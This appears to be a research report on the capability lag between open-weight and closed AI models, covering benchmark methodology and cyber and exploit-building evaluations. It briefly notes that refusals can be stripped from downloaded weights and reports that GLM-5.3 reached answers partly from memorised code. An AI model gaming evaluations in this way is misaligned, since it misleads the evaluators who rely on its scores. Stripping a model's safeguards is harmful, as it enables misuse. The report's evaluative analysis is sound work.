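The percentages that CAISI reports for whole benchmarks make the two models look closer than this. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and V4-Pro 32 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4-Pro's. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the results were 81 and 74 percent, or one and a half times the odds. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty explains some of the discrepancy. A benchmark made up equally of the 90 percent tasks and the 10 percent tasks in the table would give V4-Pro 50 percent and GPT-5.5 80 percent, which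 is only four times the odds even though the odds ratio is 14 on every task. But averaging can't easily explain why the two models tied at 96 percent on one set of mathematics problems while V4-Pro trailed by more than 30 points on abstract puzzles and on a private programming test. V4-Pro is relatively good at mathematics, which a statistical model with one θ per system cannot represent.

The overall score therefore depends on which subjects the evaluator includes and how much each one counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains in May, so cyber made up a fifth of the total. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out the abstract puzzles, on which V4-Pro had done badly, so scores from the two reports are not strictly comparable. Measuring the lag in hacking alone requires a separate index, such as the cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven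 months on that index in October 2026.

The method may also not transfer well to AI. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the human test data that the standard methods assume. One difference is the number of test-takers, since an exam board may have thousands of students and CAISI had 35 models.

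CAISI then converts points into months. V4-Pro's results were similar to those of GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI also fits straight trend lines through the scores of successive frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that these lines start with o1 because that was when frontier models began to support reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). Since 460 points correspond to about eight months, the frontier was gaining nearly 60 points a month. A straight line makes the measured lag steadier, but it also makes a sudden jump by one model look gradual.

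### Starting and stopping a clock

A simpler method needs no statistical model. The analyst sets thresholds on a benchmark, say every 5 percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each threshold to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag for those thresholds was 4.3 months.

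Anyone can check a result like this by hand, and an error on one benchmark can't distort the others. But the method works only if the benchmark has scores for the models that matter. The lag will look too short if nobody tested the closed model that would have crossed a threshold first, and too long if nobody tested the first open model to cross it. The analyst has to judge, for each threshold, whether a missing model would have changed the answer.

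Luck also distorts the measured lag. A model's score varies a little from run to run, and the first model to pass a threshold is more likely than most to have had a good run. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so the closed side has more chances of a lucky run, and the lag is counted from too early a date.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a similar idea to a composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It matches each leading open-weight release with the earliest closed model that had the same score. It matches V4-Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older, but CAISI put V4-Pro level with GPT-5. It matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

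The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of this disagreement. In DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both around two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, didn't support that. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4-Pro look weak.

### Looking back and looking forward

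The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be described as two different lags. The *backward-looking lag* is the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model has matched, which an observer could calculate in January 2025. The *forward-looking lag* is how long open models will take to match a current closed model. For o1-preview, this also turned out to be 4.3 months, but nobody could have measured it in September 2024.

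The "months behind" figures from Epoch's May estimate, CAISI and AISI all measure how long ago closed models reached the capability that open models have now matched. We won't know how long open models will take to match today's frontier until they do.

Estimating the forward-looking lag only from recent thresholds that open models have already crossed gives too short an answer. Suppose that closed models passed ten new thresholds in April and that open models had passed three of them by October. Those three lags can be no longer than six months. They might average four months, but that average would leave out the seven thresholds that open models had not yet passed. Dating each interval by the open model's release avoids this problem, since every interval in the data is then complete. It also makes this year's backward-looking lag comparable with last year's.

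The displacement argument depends on the forward-looking lag. A developer decides about a restriction when its model has just gained a capability, and *L* is the time from then until an open-weight release matches it. The backward-looking lag is a good forecast of *L* only if open models improve from their current level to the current frontier about as fast as frontier models did.

A sudden jump at the frontier breaks this assumption. In the invented example, the open-weight model stood at 136 in month 24 and the frontier at 148. Suppose a closed model released that month scores 168. The backward-looking lag is still four months, because the frontier reached 136 in month 20, but the score gap grows from 12 points to 32. Open models gained 30 points over the previous year, or 2.5 a month. At that pace, they would need almost thirteen months to reach 168, compared with almost five to reach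 148.

The usual figure for "months behind" does not change when the frontier leaps, which is when a developer is most likely to impose a restriction. AISI's figures cover a period of rapid progress up to February 2026, and it calls them "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But if what produced the leap is easy to copy, the next open-weight release may cover most of the 32 points at once.

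The forward-looking lag has varied across completed cases. According to Epoch, open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but only 4.3 months to reach the thresholds that o1-preview passed. Someone who used the GPT-4 lag to plan a restriction on o1-preview's abilities would have expected open models to take more than three times as long as they did.

### Which models count as the frontier

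A company can finish a model months before it sells it, or never sell it at all. If evaluators count only public models, the clock starts late and the lag comes out too short. Epoch gives this as one reason why its estimate may understate the true lag, since closed developers don't always release their most capable models and the ECI needs enough public benchmark results to score one. (The other reason is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.)

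CAISI's May chart compares only publicly released models. Its July assessment also includes results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent and Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. Counting Mythos Preview as the frontier therefore widens GLM-5.2's gap on that test from 20 percentage points to 36. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview doesn't change the gap.

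An estimate of the lag has to include models that developers withhold if it is used to assess the displacement argument, because withholding a model is the clearest case of a restriction. A company choosing between products can reasonably ignore those models because it isn't allowed to buy them.

CAISI's eight-month figure also measures the gap between the best American and best Chinese models, not between closed and open-weight ones. In 2026 this is often nearly the same comparison, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed models are American. But some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came out on 31 March with an ECI of 149.1, about a point above Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January. A strong closed model from China would shorten the gap between the countries without giving refused users anything to download. If an American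 company released a strong open-weight model, refused users could download it, but the Chinese frontier would not change.

The release date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The difference is only eleven days, but the company controls access until it publishes the weights.

### How evaluators run the tests

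Evaluators limit how much work a model may do on a task, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, counting the model's output in full and its input at a discount. AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens at each of its short cyber tasks. A tight limit lowers the score of a model that would have solved the task slowly. AISI checked for this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

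An attacker, however, has a budget in dollars. At the prices AISI compared, one long attack run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, it has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often gets stuck at the same place, and a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner. Still, a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller gap than one at equal tokens, at least for tasks the open model can sometimes do.

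The evaluator must also set up the open model correctly, whereas a closed model comes already set up. A faulty or cut-down installation can lower an open-weight model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using an outside host. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers, and then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup.

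Even when a model is installed correctly, small choices in testing can change its score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have measured a longer lag. Getting the best performance out of a model in this way is called *elicitation*. AISI says it made no special effort to do this for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined misuser who works with one model for months may get better results from it than either institute did.

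Sometimes an evaluator can't run the full set of tests. The joint report on Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

Safeguards also affect the measurements. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off. The public can't use the models that way, but this is the right comparison for the displacement argument, which concerns what a refused user would have had without the restriction. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into these models or into GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so on any test where they lowered its score, a misuser could get better performance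 from it than CAISI measured.

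## How far behind were open-weight models from 2024 to 2026?

In mid-2024, open-weight models were only just reaching the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By January 2025, the lag on several benchmarks had fallen to about four months. Analysts broadly agree on the trend up to that point, but their estimates of the lag since then range from two to ten months, and they disagree about whether it has kept shrinking, levelled off or grown.

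### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

In a late 2024 report, Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of GPT-4's class, came out in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4. Epoch's later index instead treats DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, as the model that caught up with GPT-4, which shortens the lag to 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also reports a lag of more than a year between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

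The closed frontier moved slowly during that time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to OpenAI's priorities, since it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. An open model that reached GPT-4's level was therefore already close to the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Epoch AI found no significant gap between its score and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024, which had been released only a month earlier.

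That ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. By December, OpenAI's full o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 29 on MATH Level 5 (competition problems), according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025, 4.3 months behind o1-preview on the thresholds both had passed.

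R1 became famous for trailing o1-preview by only 4.3 months, but it did not catch up on every test. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite of reasoning tests, it started 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, no open-weight model, including both versions of R1, had caught o1 eleven months after o1-preview. The lag behind this one generation of closed models was therefore 4.3 months on the tests where R1 did well, 8.5 months on the composite, and more than eleven months on WeirdML.

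### Estimates since R1

In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. This is far below the 14 months for GPT-4 because the average covers a range of score levels, and open models reached many of them much faster than they reached GPT-4's.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. The four months came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The eight months, which the institute treats as an upper bound, came from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time. (METR times the tasks by how long they take human experts.)

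Estimates from spring 2026 differed in much the same way. Epoch put the average lag at four months, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 came out in June, six months after GPT-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged that it matched GPT-5.2, and Cloutier and colleagues found that it outperformed GPT-5.2 on a different set of long programming and research tasks.

Then Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) conveys the mood. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, and K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to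 the US Frontier?*

K3 did less well on other tests. The analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), noted that K3 came tenth on the Vals Index, which tests AI agents on practical work. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5, which was three months older. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues use, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model and say benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

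RedMonk also asked when open models became good enough to be useful, regardless of how far the frontier had since moved. It used the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as its standard and thought open models had reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months behind a fixed capability, the kind of lag that matters for displacement.

Two later estimates are lower. Mozilla used METR's data up to 1 September to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

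| Open model's release, or period covered | Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed model matched | Lag | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | DeepSeek-V2 | GPT-4 | 14 months | Index of many benchmarks |
| July 2024 | Epoch AI (late 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 16 months | General benchmarks |
| January 2025 | Threshold count | DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview | 4.3 months | Single benchmarks |
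| May 2025 | Cloutier and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 (May version) | o1-preview | 8.5 months | Reasoning tests |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average | Average | 3.5 months | Index of many benchmarks |
| Late 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Various | Various | 4 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| Late 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Various | Various | Up to 8 months | METR task lengths |
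| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average | Average | 4 months | Index of many benchmarks |
| April 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | Long agent tasks |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months | Five domains, partly private |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months | Developer's own selection |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Several domains |
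| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Various | Various | 4.4 months | METR task lengths |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Frontier of early September | 93 days | Earlier frontier scores |

Epoch's averages and CAISI's figure for V4-Pro leave out withheld models such as Mythos Preview, so they understate the lag.

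The lag is also longer for people who want to run a model on their own hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Someone with a gaming PC may therefore have to wait closer to a year to match the frontier, compared with three or four months for someone who rents a cluster of servers to run the best open weights.

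### DeepSeek V4-Pro: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI judged it eight months behind. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. It ran the weights on rented cloud hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to check that nothing was wrong with the setup. CAISI published these scores on 1 May 2026:

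| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
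| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall capability score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4-Pro was an average of 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and PortBench (rewriting command-line programs in another programming language). CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

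This table gives some support to both estimates of the lag. DeepSeek claimed that V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro did beat it on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience, and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond. But V4-Pro was 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report covered none of these three tests, which contribute most to the estimate of an eight-month lag.

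The mathematics scores may also hide a gap, because a test has no hard questions left to separate two models when both get nearly everything right. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent and V4-Pro scored 96, so V4-Pro failed four times as often. The ratio of their odds of a correct answer is almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. A few lucky answers could account for the difference on SMT 2025, so these scores aren't good evidence of either a gap or parity.

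The eight-month estimate calls for caution. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of the hacking set, which was the only cyber benchmark, and estimated the 32 percent from that part. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for the two closed models are around six points below ARC Prize's official ones. CAISI says it combines task scores differently, so V4-Pro's 46 percent can't be compared with the official leaderboard. The chart behind the eight-month estimate used 16 benchmarks, but the published table has only nine, so readers can't reproduce the estimate from the table.

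The main published criticism is a general warning about item response theory from Jiang and colleagues. CAISI says it chose its version of the method for its simplicity and accurate predictions, and it promised a longer account. Predicting well on average answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help with a model whose strengths are as uneven as V4-Pro's.

CAISI also looked for a closed American model similar in ability and price to V4-Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested. It found only GPT-5.4 mini, a small budget model from OpenAI with an overall score of 749, released in March 2026, the month before V4-Pro. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

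### Public and private benchmarks

The split in V4-Pro's results also appears in a much larger set of data. In mid-2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 threshold crossings on the 17 benchmarks, the same method that gave a lag of 4.3 months for R1. Counting only Chinese open models barely changes the results after July 2024.

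The obvious explanation is that developers prepare for tests they can see. Benchmark questions may end up in a model's training data, or developers may build practice environments that closely mimic a public benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues say is an easy way to raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers behind the leaders do more of this. If so, public benchmarks understate how far open models lag. The 17-benchmark analysis includes speculation that the lag is longer still on real work, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

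Some biases instead make the lag on private tests look too long. To keep private questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through an outside host that promises to store nothing. These hosts sometimes serve a model badly without anyone noticing, which lowers its score. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI tasks when testers sent them to the developers' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores, in which case the lag would be measured from too early a date.

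CAISI's evaluation partly addresses the hosting problem. CAISI ran V4-Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, but still found wide gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so bad hosting can't explain the whole difference.

The public results also have weaknesses. Most scores on the older benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K come from the developers, who used different settings. Claude Opus 4.7 did the first screening of the 110 crossings, and the analysts overruled it in several cases, each time to accept a crossing it had rejected.

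The private and public benchmarks also differ in the kinds of tasks they contain. The private ones include METR's long tasks, FrontierMath's research-level problems and ARC-AGI's unusual puzzles, while the public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Open models might do worse on the private benchmarks because the tasks are longer or less familiar, even if nobody had trained for the public ones. This is the UK AI Security Institute's other explanation for the difference between four and eight months. CAISI's results are also consistent with it, since V4-Pro's widest gap was on hacking puzzles drawn from an existing training platform. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on another unusual task, reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

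Separating the two explanations would take a public and a private version of the same test, with equally difficult questions. Under either explanation, four months is a reasonable guess for the lag in a restricted capability when the work resembles a well-known benchmark, and eight months is a better one when the work is long or unfamiliar.

### Has the lag shrunk since January 2025?

Cloutier and colleagues say that open models are catching up faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. By their account, this time has roughly halved from one era to the next, most recently falling from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agent era.

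The halving of the lag, from 8.5 to 4.8 months, depends on some debatable choices. The 8.5 months runs from o1-preview to the updated R1, but other benchmarks give a lag of 4.3 months for the original R1, and from that starting point the lag grew slightly. The 4.8 months is the time Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, which came out within three weeks of Opus 4.5, did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

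Cloutier and colleagues do answer well the objection that recent lags, counted from release, might look short because closed developers now spend longer on safety tests before releasing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Even if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable only 114 days later. Counting from the end of training would therefore add about seven months to the GPT-4 lag and less than four to a lag behind Fable, making the long-run decline in the lag steeper.

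The count across 17 benchmarks suggests that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. It grew on both the public and the private benchmarks, which don't overlap, so a quirk of one test can't explain the rise.

However, part of the growth in the lag since R1 may come from how the lag is counted. A threshold enters the data only when an open model crosses it. The thresholds R1 crossed in January 2025 entered as short lags. Later models crossed the ones it missed, which added longer lags, such as the lag of about ten months from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the harder part of catching up with o1, which the data recorded late.

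The remaining measures don't settle it:

- *Epoch's index.* The average rose from 3.5 months to four, which is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch had changed its method in between. The lag held steady, as far as anyone can tell.
- *CAISI.* The lag fell from eight months in April 2026 to six in June. But the two evaluations used different sets of benchmarks, so this may not be a real fall.
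- *METR's task lengths.* The lag shrank from at most eight months in late 2025 to 4.4 in September 2026, although different analysts made the two estimates.

Mozilla calculates that the length of METR's tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. That isn't a reason to dismiss the calculation, but small errors in either doubling time would change that date substantially.

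The lag appears to have fallen steeply until early 2025 and stayed between about three and ten months since, varying more between tests than between years. Forecasts based on one index can mislead. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on a single index, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. The company didn't take this very seriously, and when it repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was still 93 days.

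## Is the lag longer for cyberattack capabilities?

Most of the benchmarks used to estimate the general lag test mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, but the abilities that developers restricted in 2026 are mainly in hacking. Several groups have therefore measured the cyber lag separately. Their estimates range from four months to about eight, about the same range as for general ability. The lag varies more between types of hacking than between hacking and general ability. Open-weight models trail by about four months on short, self-contained tasks, and by about seven months or more on long attacks that a model has to carry out alone. The gap in building exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, was very wide in June 2026 and much narrower by September.

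### Cyber scores beside general scores

In CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, the lag was shorter for cyber ability than for overall ability. CAISI judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A fair comparison needs both lags to come from the same evaluator, because differences in evaluators' methods can shift the measured lag by several months.

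Part of the reason is that GLM-5.2 is weaker in other areas. On PortBench, the unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 percent, while Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent in CAISI's May evaluation. Results like that lower the overall score but don't affect the cyber score. "Similar" is also imprecise. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, and Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent in May. GLM-5.2's result has a standard error of about 3 points, and if the error for Opus 4.6 is about as large, chance could explain the difference. But GLM-5.2 is more likely to be slightly behind Opus 4.6 than ahead of it.

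Epoch AI estimated a longer cyber lag for a later model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026), Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag, for January to May, was four months under the lenient rule for catching up and six months under the strict one. The cyber lag is therefore two or three months longer than the lenient figure and at most one month longer than the strict one. The two estimates cover different periods, and the cyber estimate describes a single model.

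The indexes also differ in which benchmarks they include. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about fifteen, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. CAISI used the CTF-Archive puzzles, ExploitBench, and results from two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. If open-weight models are worse at exploits than at other hacking work, they will look further behind on Epoch's index than on CAISI's.

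Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's measure of task length to hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study involved ten professional security experts and gave models a budget of two million tokens. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take experts about three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, estimates that the open-weight model GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

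The summary that gives this 5.7-month lag also gives 5.7 months as the time in which the frontier's task length doubles, so one of the two figures could be a copying error. If both are right, GLM-5 trailed by one doubling and could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. A cyber lag of 5.7 months falls between the two estimates of the general lag from METR's data, 4.4 months and up to eight months, so it isn't evidence that open-weight models are unusually bad at hacking.

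When the Lyptus researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with a budget of ten million tokens, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the study. Some of the increase must come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. If GLM-5 gained as much from extra tokens, its lag would stay the same, but if it tended to get stuck, a larger budget would leave it further behind.

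Open-weight models may have lagged further behind in hacking than in general ability in 2025. AISI found that those released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tests. Both ends of that range are about two months higher than for the general lag in the institute's December 2025 report. Outsiders can't check whether the two estimates are comparable, because AISI ran the cyber tests internally. In AISI's July 2026 study, the cyber lag had fallen to between four and seven months, and the difference from the general lag had largely disappeared.

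### Short, self-contained tasks

The lower end of AISI's range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding vulnerabilities or working out how a program operates. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

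AISI found that GLM-5.2's average success rate was comparable to that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, not just on average. The average mostly reflects easier tasks, since 43 of the 70 are in the two lowest levels. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises a model's success rate there by 12.5 percentage points.

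Open-weight models were also cheaper for work they could do. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and V4-Pro, at $0.28. If a closed model refuses such a task, the user can switch to an open-weight model that does it equally well for less money.

Some tests showed no gap in finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep, in separate evaluations, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in security investigations and vulnerability discovery. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* treats these results as evidence that the model is good at assisted analysis, but not that it matches Mythos in creating exploits or carrying out whole attacks. It adds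 that Claude Opus scored 35 out of 59 when run inside Graphistry's Louie.ai software, which suggests that the tools around a model can change the result.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taken at face value, these scores mean the lag in finding vulnerabilities had disappeared.

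There are reasons not to take these scores at face value. Less than one percentage point separates the three models, so their order means little. Press accounts also differ on which Anthropic model Z.ai beat. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) names Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and if they blocked any tasks, its score would understate its ability.

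A more serious problem is that CyberGym, as Axios describes it, tests whether models can find *known* vulnerabilities. A model may have read about some of them, or seen the repaired code, during training. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, measured this kind of familiarity in GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code, asking the model to find them, and reviewing how it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes this code supplied an early clue, and sometimes it supported a finding the model had already made.

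Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 relies on memory more than they do. But two models that are both very familiar with the same public code can get the same score without being equally good on code that neither was trained on. Private software would be a better test of that ability.

Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified across 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. This evidence is harder to attribute to memory, because the model can't have memorised any flaws that nobody had reported before. The ledger makes it more believable that the model can really find flaws, but it doesn't show how many Mythos 5 would have found in the same code.

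### Building exploits

Z.ai itself reported much weaker results for GLM-5.3 on exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Companies rarely understate their products' abilities at launch, so these results are more credible than GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym.

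The gap had been even wider for GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, compared with 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Yet in the same assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be only four months behind. These findings seem at first to conflict, since a model that close behind should score more than three-eighths as high as Mythos Preview.

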